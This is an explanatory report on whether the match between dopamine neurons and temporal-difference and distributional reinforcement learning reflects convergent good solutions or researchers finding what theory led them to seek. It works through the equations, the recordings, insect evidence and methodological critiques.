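# Do matches between brain reward signals and AI algorithms show convergence or theory-guided search?

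## What temporal difference errors and distributional codes are

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from rewards and punishments without being shown the right action. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have used its algorithms to interpret dopamine neurons, a small population of midbrain cells whose firing changes when an animal gets a reward or a sign that one is coming. The recordings have resembled the algorithms closely enough that many researchers now describe these cells in reinforcement learning terms.

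Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) reported one match between brain reward signals and an AI algorithm in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*. AI researchers had recently improved game-playing programs by having them predict the whole spread of rewards they might get, where older methods predict only the average. The team looked for the same kind of prediction in recordings from mice and reported strong evidence that the brain makes it too. Evolution and engineers may have arrived at the same method because it is good, or the team may have found the pattern because an AI algorithm had given them that pattern to look for. The answer depends a good deal on what exactly the algorithms predict, so this section starts with them.

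### Reward, value and prediction error

In this field, a reward is a number that can stand for a drop of juice or points in a video game. The reward function determines what a learner is rewarded for and how much. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* writes it as R(s), the reward a learner can expect in situation s.

Value is the total future reward that a learner expects from a situation or an action, so it is broader than immediate reward. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, illustrate the difference with American football. Most plays move the ball without scoring, so a team that counted only the points from the current play would choose badly. A ball close to the end zone has high value even before anyone scores. Most versions of the theory also give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ (between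 0 and 1) once for each step of delay. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, offers one interpretation, in which the episode has probability 1 − γ of ending at each step before the reward arrives.

The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward predicted. A learning rule is the procedure that changes a learner's estimates or behaviour after each experience. The simplest learning rule adds a fraction of the error to the old prediction. If a dog first predicts a reward of 0 but receives 1 each time, and the fraction is one half, its prediction rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and so on towards 1.

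The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule of this kind in 1972. Part of its appeal is that it explains an odd result called blocking. Teach a dog that a bell predicts meat, then present the bell together with a light, again followed by meat. The dog salivates less to the light alone than a dog with no earlier bell training does. The light came before meat every time, but the bell already predicted the meat, which left almost no error for the dog to learn from. (Daw and Tobler add that other explanations of blocking exist.)

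The reward function and the learning rule are separate parts of a learner. The rule takes the reward as an input and does not specify its source, so two animals could correct their predictions by the same arithmetic while one learned to seek sugar and the other company.

### The temporal difference error

Rescorla and Wagner's rule compares expected and actual reward only once per trial, so it handles events within a trial poorly. Suppose a bell already predicts food, and an experimenter now pairs a click with the bell but gives no food. Animals can learn to salivate to the click. The rule predicts the opposite, because the animal expected food and got none, which makes the error negative.

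Temporal difference learning, or TD learning, gets round this by computing an error at every moment. The TD error is the reward just received, plus the new value estimate, minus the old one:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the estimate for the situation the learner is leaving and V(next) the estimate for the one it is entering. The learner then corrects the estimate for the situation it left, with a learning rate α between 0 and 1:

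V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

V(next) stands in for all the rewards still to come, so the learner can update at once instead of waiting for the episode to finish. But V(next) is itself a guess, perhaps a bad one, so the learner is using one guess to improve another. In their 2020 review, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues point out that this bootstrapping can be made to work well in practice, even where theory doesn't guarantee that the estimates settle.

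In a simple example of the rule, an animal sees a cue, waits through a delay, and gets a reward of 1. Here α = 0.5, γ = 1, and both estimates, V(cue) and V(delay), start at zero. The value of the time between trials stays at zero because the animal can't tell when the next cue will come, a simplification that Daw and Tobler also make.

| Trial | Error at cue onset | Error as the delay begins | Error at reward | V(cue) afterwards | V(delay) afterwards |
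|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

On trial 1, the error is zero until the reward arrives. The reward is completely unexpected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of that error is added to V(delay). On trial 2, the reward produces an error of only 0.5, but the step from cue to delay now produces an error of 0.5 too, because it takes the animal from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.5. Half of the error from that step is added to V(cue), so on trial 3 the cue's arrival produces an error for the first time, 0.25, before the reward arrives.

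The three errors in each row add up to 1 because, when γ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave only the reward. Training therefore moves the error from the reward back to the earliest event the animal could not predict. After many trials, the error is 1 at cue onset and 0 everywhere else. If the experimenter then withholds the reward, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

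Dopamine neurons in trained animals behave much like this. According to Daw and Tobler, they fire in a burst at a cue that predicts reward, respond less to a reward the better the cue predicted it, and fire below their usual rate when an expected reward fails to come. Starkweather and Uchida note that Rescorla and Wagner's model does not represent time within a trial, so it would not necessarily produce the response to the cue or a dip at the time the missing reward was expected. Jensen traces the dopamine account to a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, and adds that later findings have challenged its simple form.

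### Learning the spread of possible rewards

A TD learner learns the average reward. If a cue predicts a reward of either 2 or 6 with equal probability, the learner's estimate rises after each 6, falls after each 2, and hovers around 4. It would also settle at 4 if the reward were always 4, so the average doesn't distinguish the gamble from the certain reward. The difference would matter to an animal that needs at least 5 to survive the night, because only the gamble could provide enough.

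Distributional reinforcement learning means learning the whole spread of possible rewards. The version that researchers compare with dopamine neurons keeps many predictors side by side and gives each its own pair of learning rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones:

V ← V + α⁺δ when δ is above zero

V ← V + α⁻δ when δ is zero or below

The ratio τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) compares a predictor's learning rates for positive errors (α⁺) and negative errors (α⁻). When τ is 0.5, positive and negative errors of the same size change the prediction equally, and when τ is lower, negative errors change it more.

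Where does such a predictor settle? It stops drifting when the upward and downward corrections balance on average. For the gamble between 2 and 6 the balance is

α⁺(6 − V) = α⁻(V − 2)

and solving for V gives V = 2 + 4τ. A predictor with τ = 0.25 therefore settles at 3, one with τ = 0.5 at 4, and one with τ = 0.75 at 5. (To check the lowest: at V = 3 a reward of 6 pulls up with strength 0.25 × 3, a reward of 2 pulls down with strength 0.75 × 1, and both come to 0.75.) Now replace the gamble with a certain reward of 4. Each predictor goes on making errors until it reaches 4 and makes none afterwards, whatever its two rates are, so all three settle at 4. The three predictors spread out when the reward is uncertain and bunch together when it isn't, and a reader of the whole set could tell the gamble from the sure thing. Langdon and Daw (2020), in *Beyond the average view of dopamine*, accordingly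 describe the neural version as a readout of risk.

Statisticians use the term expectile for the value a predictor settles on when it weights positive and negative errors unequally. With equal weights, that value is the mean. Researchers also call high-τ predictors optimistic and low-τ predictors pessimistic, but these terms are slightly exaggerated. As Dabney and colleagues explain, an optimistic predictor forecasts one of the better outcomes that can actually happen. In the gamble, no predictor ever goes above 6.

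Distributional reinforcement learning is a family of algorithms whose differences matter for the comparison with brains. The original deep-learning version stored the spread of outcomes as a histogram, and Lowet and colleagues think it is unclear whether neurons could do that. A later version uses only the sign of each error and moves the prediction by a fixed step. Its predictors settle at quantiles, the points that split the outcomes into fixed fractions. In the gamble, the pessimistic predictor would then move to 2 and the optimistic one to 6, while the middle one could settle anywhere between. Expectiles suit dopamine neurons better because a neuron's response grows with the size of the error. For their Atari-playing program, Dabney and colleagues used a compromise in which corrections grew with the error up to a limit and stayed constant beyond it. Their simulated neurons had no such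 limit, so the algorithm that played Atari and the one they fitted to the mice are closely related but not quite the same.

### What the distributional rule predicts about neurons

Suppose that each dopamine neuron signals the error of one predictor, and that this error trains the same predictor. An animal is offered the gamble until its predictors settle at 3, 4 and 5, and then it receives a reward of 4. The error is +1 for the pessimistic predictor, 0 for the middle one and −1 for the optimistic one. The same reward should therefore push one neuron above its baseline firing rate and another below it.

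A neuron's reversal point is the reward size at which its response switches from below baseline to above it. Ordinary TD learning predicts that every reversal point will be at the mean, 4, apart from measurement noise, while the distributional rule predicts reversal points at 3, 4 and 5.

A further prediction is harder to satisfy by accident. If the asymmetry shows in the firing itself, a graph of a neuron's response against reward size should have a kink at the reversal point, with slope α⁺ above it and α⁻ below. An experimenter can then calculate τ from the two slopes. The neuron with τ = 0.75 has the steeper upper slope and should reverse at 5, while the neuron with τ = 0.25 has the steeper lower slope and should reverse at 3. Across many cells, the reversal point should rise with τ. Cells that differed only in excitability might also have scattered reversal points, but there would be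 no reason for those points to vary with the slopes.

Lowet and colleagues call this correlation a unique prediction of distributional learning. That holds only as long as no rival theory predicts the same recordings. A control does at least follow from the arithmetic. When the reward is always 4, the slopes should still differ from cell to cell but the reversal points should not, so the correlation should disappear.

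The prediction also depends on where the asymmetry arises. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, most theoretical work produces the asymmetry with unequal learning rates, whereas in the 2020 recordings it appeared in the firing of the dopamine neurons themselves. If the cells downstream did all the unequal weighting, dopamine neurons could have identical slopes and still have different reversal points. A missing correlation between slopes and reversal points would therefore count against the version of the distributional account that places the asymmetry in dopamine firing, but not the version that places it downstream.

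### The cells and the recordings

Most dopamine neurons lie in the midbrain, mainly in two neighbouring areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. They send long fibres to the amygdala, the frontal cortex and the striatum, which is the most relevant target here. Most signals entering the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that many researchers think help select actions, arrive through the striatum. Its principal cells receive signals from the cortex and dopamine from the midbrain, often on the same small branches, so dopamine is well placed to change how strongly a sight or sound drives an action.

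A macaque has only about 100,000 dopamine neurons but 31 million neurons in the striatum, and a single dopamine fibre can release dopamine at around 500,000 sites. Dopamine neurons are also electrically coupled, so they tend to fire together. Daw and Tobler, writing six years before the distributional result, argued that this wiring suits broadcasting a single number, such as a prediction error, nearly everywhere.

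A distributional code needs loops that stay at least partly separate, so that a pessimistic neuron trains a pessimistic predictor and receives input back from it. Lowet and colleagues concede that full separation would be unrealistic, but they cite supporting evidence that dopamine fibres branch much less widely in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum than in the upper part. They also report that the algorithm tolerates a good deal of crosstalk between neighbouring fibres, provided that optimistic and pessimistic cells are arranged in some spatial order. Ordinary TD learning doesn't need this order, so the distributional code requires an extra assumption about anatomy.

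Asymmetry could also come from the striatum, whose cells fall largely into two types, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* starts from the view that D1 cells learn mostly from positive TD errors and D2 cells mostly from negative ones. The D1 cells' estimates would then be biased upward and the D2 cells' estimates downward. Together, the two types would carry some information about the spread of rewards, even if all dopamine neurons sent the same signal.

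Most of the evidence comes from single-neuron recording. An experimenter lowers very fine wires into the brain until they pick up the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of individual cells. The Harvard laboratory that supplied the 2020 data used tetrodes, bundles of four wires, in mice. The wires alone don't show a cell's type, so the laboratory had genetically modified the dopamine neurons to respond to light. A cell that reliably fires when light comes down an optical fibre is a dopamine neuron. The analyst then counts spikes in a time window after a cue or a reward, subtracts the baseline, and averages over trials.

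That leaves one number per cell per event to compare with δ. Positive prediction errors are easier to compare than negative ones because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, at about 0.1 to 7 spikes a second by Daw and Tobler's figures, so their firing rates have little room to fall. A large disappointment and a moderate one may both silence a cell. In finer analyses, the pauses last longer after worse disappointments, but a slope fitted below the reversal point still relies on a narrow range of firing rates, and α⁻, and therefore τ, depends on that slope.

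### Three claims that a match can support

Here, a "match" means a reported correspondence between a recorded neural signal and a quantity that an algorithm computes. People draw at least three conclusions from matches, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest conclusion is that firing rises with δ, the TD error. Recordings can establish this, but the response to the cue alone is not enough. In the table above, the error at cue onset equals V(cue) on every trial because the state before the cue has zero value, so a neuron that signalled value would respond to the cue in the same way as one that signalled TD error. To tell the two apart, an experimenter also has to look at the response to the reward, where the error shrinks as the prediction improves.

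A stronger conclusion is that the brain runs the algorithm, meaning that it computes δ by comparing successive estimates and then uses δ to change those estimates. Correlation doesn't establish this, since a signal can track a quantity that plays no part in producing it. Jensen cites experiments in which artificial stimulation of dopamine neurons drives learning, so the signal can cause learning as well as track δ. But many learning rules would respond to a teaching signal, so these experiments don't by themselves show that the brain uses the TD update. For the distributional version, Dabney and colleagues listed a more specific test among their untested predictions. Stimulating only the channels with a particular degree of optimism should change the shape of the distribution that the animal learns.

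The most ambitious conclusion is that the brain runs the algorithm because it is a good solution. This is a claim about origins, which even a complete wiring diagram could not settle. The brain might use a method because it inherited it from some older function, or because its cells happened to make it easy to implement. Showing that the brain uses the method because it works well requires specifying what problem the brain faces and why the method solves it better than the available alternatives. Success in AI is some evidence, but it may not carry over to the brain. Distributional methods raised the scores of one well-known game-playing program by as much as two and a half times, yet the improved program still chose its moves by the average of the predicted distribution. Researchers mostly attribute the gain to the richer training signal that a distribution gives to the inner layers of a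 deep network. Lowet and colleagues note that the benefit for estimating the average disappears in a single-layer linear network. When they wrote, no one had tested whether the brain benefits in the way a deep network does.

In practice, researchers do not keep the three conclusions separate. In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, an article for the AI company DeepMind, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) first observe that dopamine responses represented prediction errors, then propose that the brain uses a TD algorithm, and finally argue that their discovery "validates distributional reinforcement learning", since the brain, the most intelligent thing we know of, already uses it. The last step treats the brain's use of a method as evidence that the method is good, which is reasonable only if the brain does use the method and brains tend to end up with good ones.

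The word "convergence" can also blur two claims. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Mammalian Brain*, report "a remarkable degree of convergence" between the algorithm and the brain, which might mean only that the two look alike. In this report, convergence means that two separate processes arrive at the same solution because it is a good solution to a shared problem. Resemblance is easier to show than separateness or the reason for the match. Separateness is open to question here because prediction-error learning came into computer science partly from the study of animals.

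Theory-guided search means using an existing theory to choose hypotheses, tasks, neurons or analyses. Nobody disputes that this happened in the 2020 case, since Dabney and colleagues say that AI research inspired their hypothesis. The practice is legitimate, because researchers have to start from some hypothesis and a guided search can find something real.

Convergence is a claim about why the brain has the signal, while theory-guided search is about how scientists came to notice it, so both could be true of the same finding. They conflict over how strong the finding is as evidence about how brains learn. If a search for distributional codes would have found something that looked like one in almost any brain, finding one is very weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the search could easily have failed, because the reversal points might have clustered at the mean or been unrelated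 to the slopes.

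## The case that brains and AI systems converged on good solutions

If a search for reward codes could easily have failed and did not, its success needs an explanation. One candidate is that the algorithms are good. The argument runs as follows:

1. Animals and artificial agents face the same problem. Both must predict rewards that arrive late, and both have only limited experience to learn from.
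2. Few methods solve this problem well.
3. Natural selection and engineering both favour methods that perform well.
4. Brains and AI systems should therefore tend to end up with similar methods, and a match is a sign that they did.

People who hold this view often also treat the match as evidence in favour of the algorithm. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) assume that very few of the vast number of possible designs for human-level AI work. The brain is the only design known to work, so it makes sense to compare algorithms with it. They write that finding a known algorithm in the brain is "strong support for its plausibility as an integral component" of general intelligence. They meant this partly as advice to engineers, who should probably keep working on an algorithm that performs poorly in machines if it turns out to be central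 to the brain.

Dabney and Kurth-Nelson rely on the same inference when they claim that the dopamine result validates distributional reinforcement learning. Varied predictions speed up learning in artificial networks, but the two researchers only "speculate" that the brain might use them for the same reason. The validation argument depends heavily on that speculation. If the brain uses varied predictions for some unrelated reason, finding them there is much weaker evidence that engineers should use them.

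A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a brain would use an algorithm with probability 0.6 if it were among the best available, and with probability 0.2 if it were merely adequate. Finding the algorithm in a brain then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which turns even odds that it is among the best into odds of 3 to 1. If both probabilities were 0.6, the ratio would be 1 and the finding would leave the odds unchanged. The argument therefore depends on how good these algorithms are, what they are good for, and which other algorithms would have worked.

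### What TD learning gains and what it costs

The obvious alternative to TD learning is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a learner waits for each episode to finish, adds up the rewards that followed a given situation, and averages those totals over many episodes. This is right on average, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the learner can't update until the episode ends, and that the totals vary a lot because each one includes every random reward along the way. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) shows that the variance of a Monte Carlo estimate is the sum of the variances of the stretches that make up the episode, so long delays make the estimate especially noisy.

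A TD update uses one reward, one transition and the learner's existing estimate of what comes next, so it varies much less than a Monte Carlo update. Richard Sutton proposed the method in 1988 and tested it on a random walk with five positions, where it settled faster than Monte Carlo and needed less data.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, explain TD learning's advantage using the example of a shop that tests 100 designs for a web page. Some visitors click through to the checkout, and a few of those buy. Monte Carlo values each design by the fraction of its own visitors who buy. TD learning estimates the buying rate at the checkout from everyone who got there, whichever design they saw, and multiplies that rate by each design's click rate.

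A made-up example shows how much this can help. Suppose each design gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click, and 10% of those who click buy. Each design then makes about 5 sales, so the Monte Carlo estimate has a standard error of about 45% of its value. The TD estimate has a standard error of only about 14%, because it uses about 50 clicks per design and 5,000 checkout visits across all designs. A foraging animal could benefit in the same way if many paths lead to one water hole.

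Cheikhi and Russo prove that, in problems with a finite number of situations, this sharing of data completely determines how much TD learning reduces the error in value estimates. The reduction can be "enormous or nonexistent". In one simulation with 120 steps, five possible situations at each step and 2,000 recorded episodes, TD learning's mean squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. TD learning did up to 100 times better at estimating the difference in value between two starting points, which an animal needs to choose between them.

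TD learning has almost none of this advantage in the standard dopamine experiment, where one cue leads through one delay to one reward and there are no other paths to share data with. In the previous section's worked example, TD learning was the slower method. Its V(cue) was still 0 after the first trial and reached 0.6875 after the fourth. A Monte Carlo learner with the same learning rate would have moved V(cue) directly towards the reward, to 0.5 after the first trial and 0.9375 after the fourth. A defender of convergence can reply that brains evolved outside the laboratory, where paths often cross. That is plausible, but evidence that TD learning is the better method then has to come from natural environments.

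The drawback of TD learning is bias. Suppose one of the shop's pages makes a misleading promise, and people who clicked on it leave as soon as they see the real price. TD learning treats everyone at the checkout alike, so it overestimates that page's value. The learner could treat "checkout after the misleading page" as a separate situation, but doing this for every page would leave no shared data, and TD learning would lose its advantage. Whether TD learning is a good method therefore depends on how the learner divides the world into situations.

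TD learning has further drawbacks when a learner has too many situations to store separately and must approximate. Cheikhi and Russo note that the main theoretical guarantee for TD learning then allows a larger final error than Monte Carlo's. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, Monte Carlo avoids the risk that the estimates diverge, though it is often much less efficient. Learners can also mix the two methods using a family of algorithms called TD(λ). Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step TD rule, setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo, and the values between trade variance against bias. The best setting depends on the task, so even a brain that had found the best method for its environment would not necessarily have found the one-step rule.

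### When learning the whole distribution helps

Researchers had long studied the spread of future rewards for special purposes, such as avoiding risk. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this spread mattered for reinforcement learning in general. Their algorithm got state-of-the-art scores on Atari games, though it was less clear why the algorithm worked.

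Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared two learners given exactly the same experience, one that learned averages and one that learned distributions. When the learners kept a separate entry for each situation and used the usual updates, the average of each learned distribution equalled the other learner's average at every step. The same was true of learners that predict from a weighted sum of fixed features, as long as the update had a particular form. In these cases, if both learners choose actions by the average, they behave identically, and learning the distribution gains nothing.

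Experiments on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum, mostly agreed with the theory. With fixed features, the average learner was faster, and the distributional learners did badly when they had few features. When a small neural network learned the features, the 2017 distributional algorithm generally beat the average learner, though both eventually reached the same level. A different distributional algorithm still struggled, so distributional learning does not always help, even with a neural network.

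Predicting distributions could give a network's inner layers a richer training signal than predicting averages. For example, one position in a game might always lead to 4 points, while another leads to either 2 or 6 with equal probability. A network that only has to output the average can treat the two positions as the same. To output the distribution, it has to find features that distinguish them, and those features may be useful if the agent changes its strategy.

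The benefit would carry over to the brain if dopamine errors help to shape the brain's own features. That is possible, since dopamine reaches the frontal cortex as well as the striatum. But if dopamine mainly adjusts the connections from cortex to striatum, and the cortex has already formed its features by other means, the brain looks more like the learners with fixed features. (Lyle and colleagues did not test the expectile version that researchers compare with dopamine neurons, so their results are only a rough guide here.)

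An animal might also use the distribution to seek or avoid risk. That would be a good reason to have it, but the Atari programs chose their moves by its average. The brain and the programs would then be using similar methods to solve different problems, but the convergence argument requires them to be solving the same problem.

### Whether hard problems leave few solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins give the most developed defence of the claim that few methods work in their contravariance principle, published in 2024. They argue that a huge range of networks could learn to tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into a thousand categories. If every system that solves a hard task can also solve an easy one, then the hard task can't have more solutions than the easy one, and two systems that solve the hard task are more likely to resemble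 each other. Their main evidence is that networks trained only to label images can predict the responses of neurons in the monkey visual system. They do not claim that any task has only one solution.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved theorems based on a version of this idea. They consider two networks that solve the same sufficiently hard task and contain no redundant units. If a simple linear transformation maps the representations in a late layer of one network onto those of the other, the earlier layers will almost always match too, down to the responses of individual units. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable" for solutions of this kind. Whether brains are free of redundant units remains an open question, though they speculate that evolution would favour this because it saves energy. They also assume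 that learning does not steer networks towards the rare exceptions to the theorems.

Even if all of this holds for brains, the theorems cover trained networks, not the procedures that trained them. Two networks could end up with the same representations even if one learned by TD and the other by Monte Carlo. The dopamine matches concern the learning rule, so the convergence argument would need a different result showing that only a few rules can learn hard tasks in a realistic amount of time. Another problem is that waiting for water after a smell is a very simple task. Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to avoid highly simplified tasks because these have too many solutions.

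Experiments show that small networks can solve such tasks in different ways. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), 400 networks trained on the same simple task fell into several types of solution. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found different internal structures in networks trained on the same task with the same objective, although one feature of the rhythm-producing cells largely persisted across runs. These results are consistent with contravariance, which predicts variety on easy tasks.

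A more basic objection is that a task's solutions can be few without being similar. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) argues that a few very different solutions can let a system vary more than many nearly identical ones. If a hard task had only three solutions, with nothing in common, a brain and a machine could both solve it without matching.

Many methods can learn from reward. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, stress that reinforcement learning names a problem, and that researchers have developed a wide variety of algorithms for it. Some learn values directly, others learn what each action leads to and plan ahead, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo combined planning with learned values. Cheikhi and Russo report that most successful applications use TD learning. This supports the convergence view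 because it is evidence that TD learning is unusually useful, though it doesn't show that the alternatives would have failed an animal.

### Prediction errors in insects

If several lineages had separately evolved the ability to learn from prediction errors, that would be good evidence that the method is useful. Insects are a good group to check because their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 500 million years ago.

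In *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, Terao and Mizunami (2017) taught crickets to associate smells with salt water and found blocking, the effect that Rescorla and Wagner's rule explains. Competition between cues could produce blocking too, so they also rely on auto-blocking, a related effect that they believe rules out the alternatives.

Crickets seem to differ from mammals in their chemistry. *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* proposes that in crickets, neurons releasing octopamine, a relative of dopamine, carry prediction errors about reward, while dopamine neurons carry prediction errors about punishment. This was a hypothesis, and the paper left recordings from these neurons to future work.

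In fruit flies, *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* found that learning depends on how much reward the fly expects. The fly's wiring diagram includes feedback from the output cells of its learning centre, the mushroom body, to its dopamine neurons. That feedback could carry the prediction to subtract from the reward, but the mechanism remained unclear. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, built a model on this idea, replacing earlier models in which dopamine neurons signalled the reward itself. It reproduced a broad range of experiments, and it also showed that an animal can learn from prediction errors without showing blocking. Blocking is therefore an uncertain guide in both directions. (Two years earlier, Bennett and Nowotny (2019), in *Learning a reward distribution with reward prediction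 errors*, had modelled a fly that learns a whole distribution of rewards, but a model is not evidence that flies do this.)

If insects and mammals both compute prediction errors, they may have evolved the method separately or inherited it from a common ancestor. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* notes that dopamine influences learning in both vertebrates and invertebrates, so their common ancestor may already have used it to change connections between neurons. If that ancestor also subtracted a prediction from the reward, the method needed to evolve only once. If it signalled only the reward, the two lineages evolved at least the subtraction separately. The possible role of octopamine in crickets hints at separate histories, but it is weak evidence because a lineage could change its chemical messenger and keep the same circuit.

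If insects and mammals inherited the method from a common ancestor, they would be one case of evolution finding it, not two. The method would probably still be valuable, since the signal would have lasted 500 million years. The insect results also concern the difference between expected and actual outcomes, which Rescorla and Wagner's simpler rule already includes, so they support learning from errors in general more than they support the moment-by-moment TD error.

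### Whether "good enough" would predict the same match

A learning rule only needs to be good enough for an animal to survive and reproduce, and natural selection does not require the best one. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon coined the verb "to satisfice" for settling on something good enough. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) applies the term to evolution, which often produces many adequate solutions to the same problem, such as flight.

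Engineers also select for different things than evolution does, although both processes favour performance. An AI researcher can keep a method because it raises a benchmark score and pay for the extra computation, whereas an animal has to grow the circuit from living cells, supply it with energy and survive its own early mistakes.

Brains and AI systems could match even if evolution and engineers both satisficed, settling for any learning rule that was good enough. If ten rules were good enough and each process arrived at one of them at random, they would agree one time in ten. If both reliably found the single best rule, they would agree every time, so a match would favour optimisation over satisficing by 10 to 1. This evidence is weaker when fewer rules are adequate, which weakens any argument for optimisation that starts from the premise that there are few. If only one rule worked at all,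 a match would be certain under either hypothesis. That would still be convergence, but it would not show that either process had chosen the best of many options.

The choice is unlikely to be random, though, because both processes probably reach simple methods early. Correcting a prediction by a fraction of its error takes one subtraction and one multiplication, and it is hard to think of a simpler learning rule. If both processes tend to find simple methods first, satisficing predicts the match almost as strongly as optimisation does, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. TD learning is more complex because the learner has to compare estimates from successive moments. A match with the full TD error is therefore better evidence of optimisation than a match with a simple prediction error.

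A distributional code could arise from ordinary variation in how cells weight positive and negative errors, together with partly separate loops, even if knowing the spread of rewards had never helped any animal. Researchers could test this by making the weights more uniform across an animal's dopamine neurons and seeing whether it then learns more slowly or handles risk worse.

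## The case that researchers found what they were looking for

Supporters of convergence take the matches as given and ask why brains would have such signals, while critics ask how scientists came to report them. In the strongest version of their case, critics argue that scientists who already know the theory make a series of choices, each sensible on its own, and that most of these choices make a match more likely whether or not the brain runs the algorithm. These critics accept that dopamine neurons respond to rewards much as researchers describe, and they accuse nobody of faking data or carelessness. If they are right, the literature would fill up with matches even if the theory were wrong, or were only one of several that fit.

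Nathaniel Daw has described making one such choice. *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, a 2024 article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, reports that his collaborator Ben Engelhard had puzzling recordings from the dopamine neurons of mice in a virtual maze. Daw advised him to fit them to the standard reward prediction error model, sure that it would explain them. It didn't, because some neurons responded to things the mice saw and others to movement or to the demands of the task. The group published the result in 2019, and Daw now says he was "just so blinded". His story also counts a little against the view it illustrates, because he noticed that the model didn't fit.

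### How a theory shapes a result

Researchers have to pick an algorithm to compare with the brain before they can report a match. *Étude in algorithmic neuroscience* (2021), an essay on the distributional result, recommends that neuroscientists ask what an AI would do, because the answer comes with concrete details to test. This is good advice, but it limits what a match can show about convergence. AI researchers keep methods that perform well, so neuroscientists who borrow from them will mostly test good algorithms, and nearly every match will be with a good one, whatever brains are like. To learn whether brains favour good algorithms, researchers would also have to test poor ones and see whether they match less often.

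Exact theories are also easier to match with data than loose ones. The philosophers Colombo and Wright (2016), in *Explanatory pluralism*, compare three hypotheses about dopamine: that it signals reward prediction error, that it regulates motivation, arousal and pleasure, and that it makes cues attractive, so that the animal wants what they predict (incentive salience). They judge that each has some support, that none covers everything, and that different research communities rely on different ones. They also note that incentive salience has no single formal model that yields quantitative predictions. Without such predictions, researchers can't report a numerical match, so prediction error could have most of the matches simply because it is the easiest to compare with data. However, an exact theory also has more ways to be wrong. Colombo (2013), in *Deep and beautiful. The reward prediction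 error hypothesis of dopamine*, separates the success of the prediction error hypothesis from its depth, and asks under what conditions researchers may call it deeper than incentive salience.

The experimenter then chooses a task, which limits what the experiment can find. If only the size and timing of a reward vary, the activity of almost any responsive neuron will correlate with something computed from size and timing. The classic studies used highly trained animals, which give a strong prediction error signal. Joshua Dudman of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that most tests still use animals that have almost finished training. Such animals have little left to learn, so they are an odd choice for testing a learning rule. Researchers have also run many experiments on whether dopamine follows value, but far fewer on whether it carries information about features of a reward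 that don't affect its value.

Experiments using other tasks have produced different results. Jesse Goldberg's group at Cornell found that dopamine neurons in songbirds signal errors in the bird's own singing. When a potential mate was answering a male's song, his dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and responded to her call instead. An experiment that offered only water, with no female present, could not have found this.

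Researchers also decide which neurons to analyse. If a laboratory keeps only cells that fire more for unexpected rewards than for expected ones, its selection rule guarantees that the average cell will seem to signal prediction errors. Identifying dopamine neurons with light avoids this problem, because the test doesn't depend on how a cell responds to reward. But a team may still drop some of the identified cells, and researchers had to make such choices in the distributional studies. The theory's scope also affects which neurons count as evidence. Colombo and Wright point out that the hypothesis, as three theorists formulated it in 1996, covers only brief changes in firing in the ventral tegmental area and doesn't claim that every dopamine neuron encodes only prediction errors. That caution is reasonable, but it also means that a neuron that doesn't match can be treated as outside the theory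 instead of counting against it.

The TD rule specifies how to correct value estimates, but modellers must choose how the learner divides time into situations, and different divisions give different errors. In 1998 Jeffrey Hollerman and Wolfram Schultz sometimes gave trained monkeys a reward half a second early. The dopamine neurons responded strongly, as TD learning predicts. But the standard model gave each moment after the cue its own value, whether or not the reward had already come. It therefore also predicted a dip in firing at the usual reward time, and the neurons showed none. Modellers suggested two repairs. In one, the reward resets the model's clock, and in the other, the animal infers which stage of the trial it is in, so after an early reward it expects nothing more. Both are plausible, and the second applies to many other situations, but both came after the result, and neither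 changed the TD rule.

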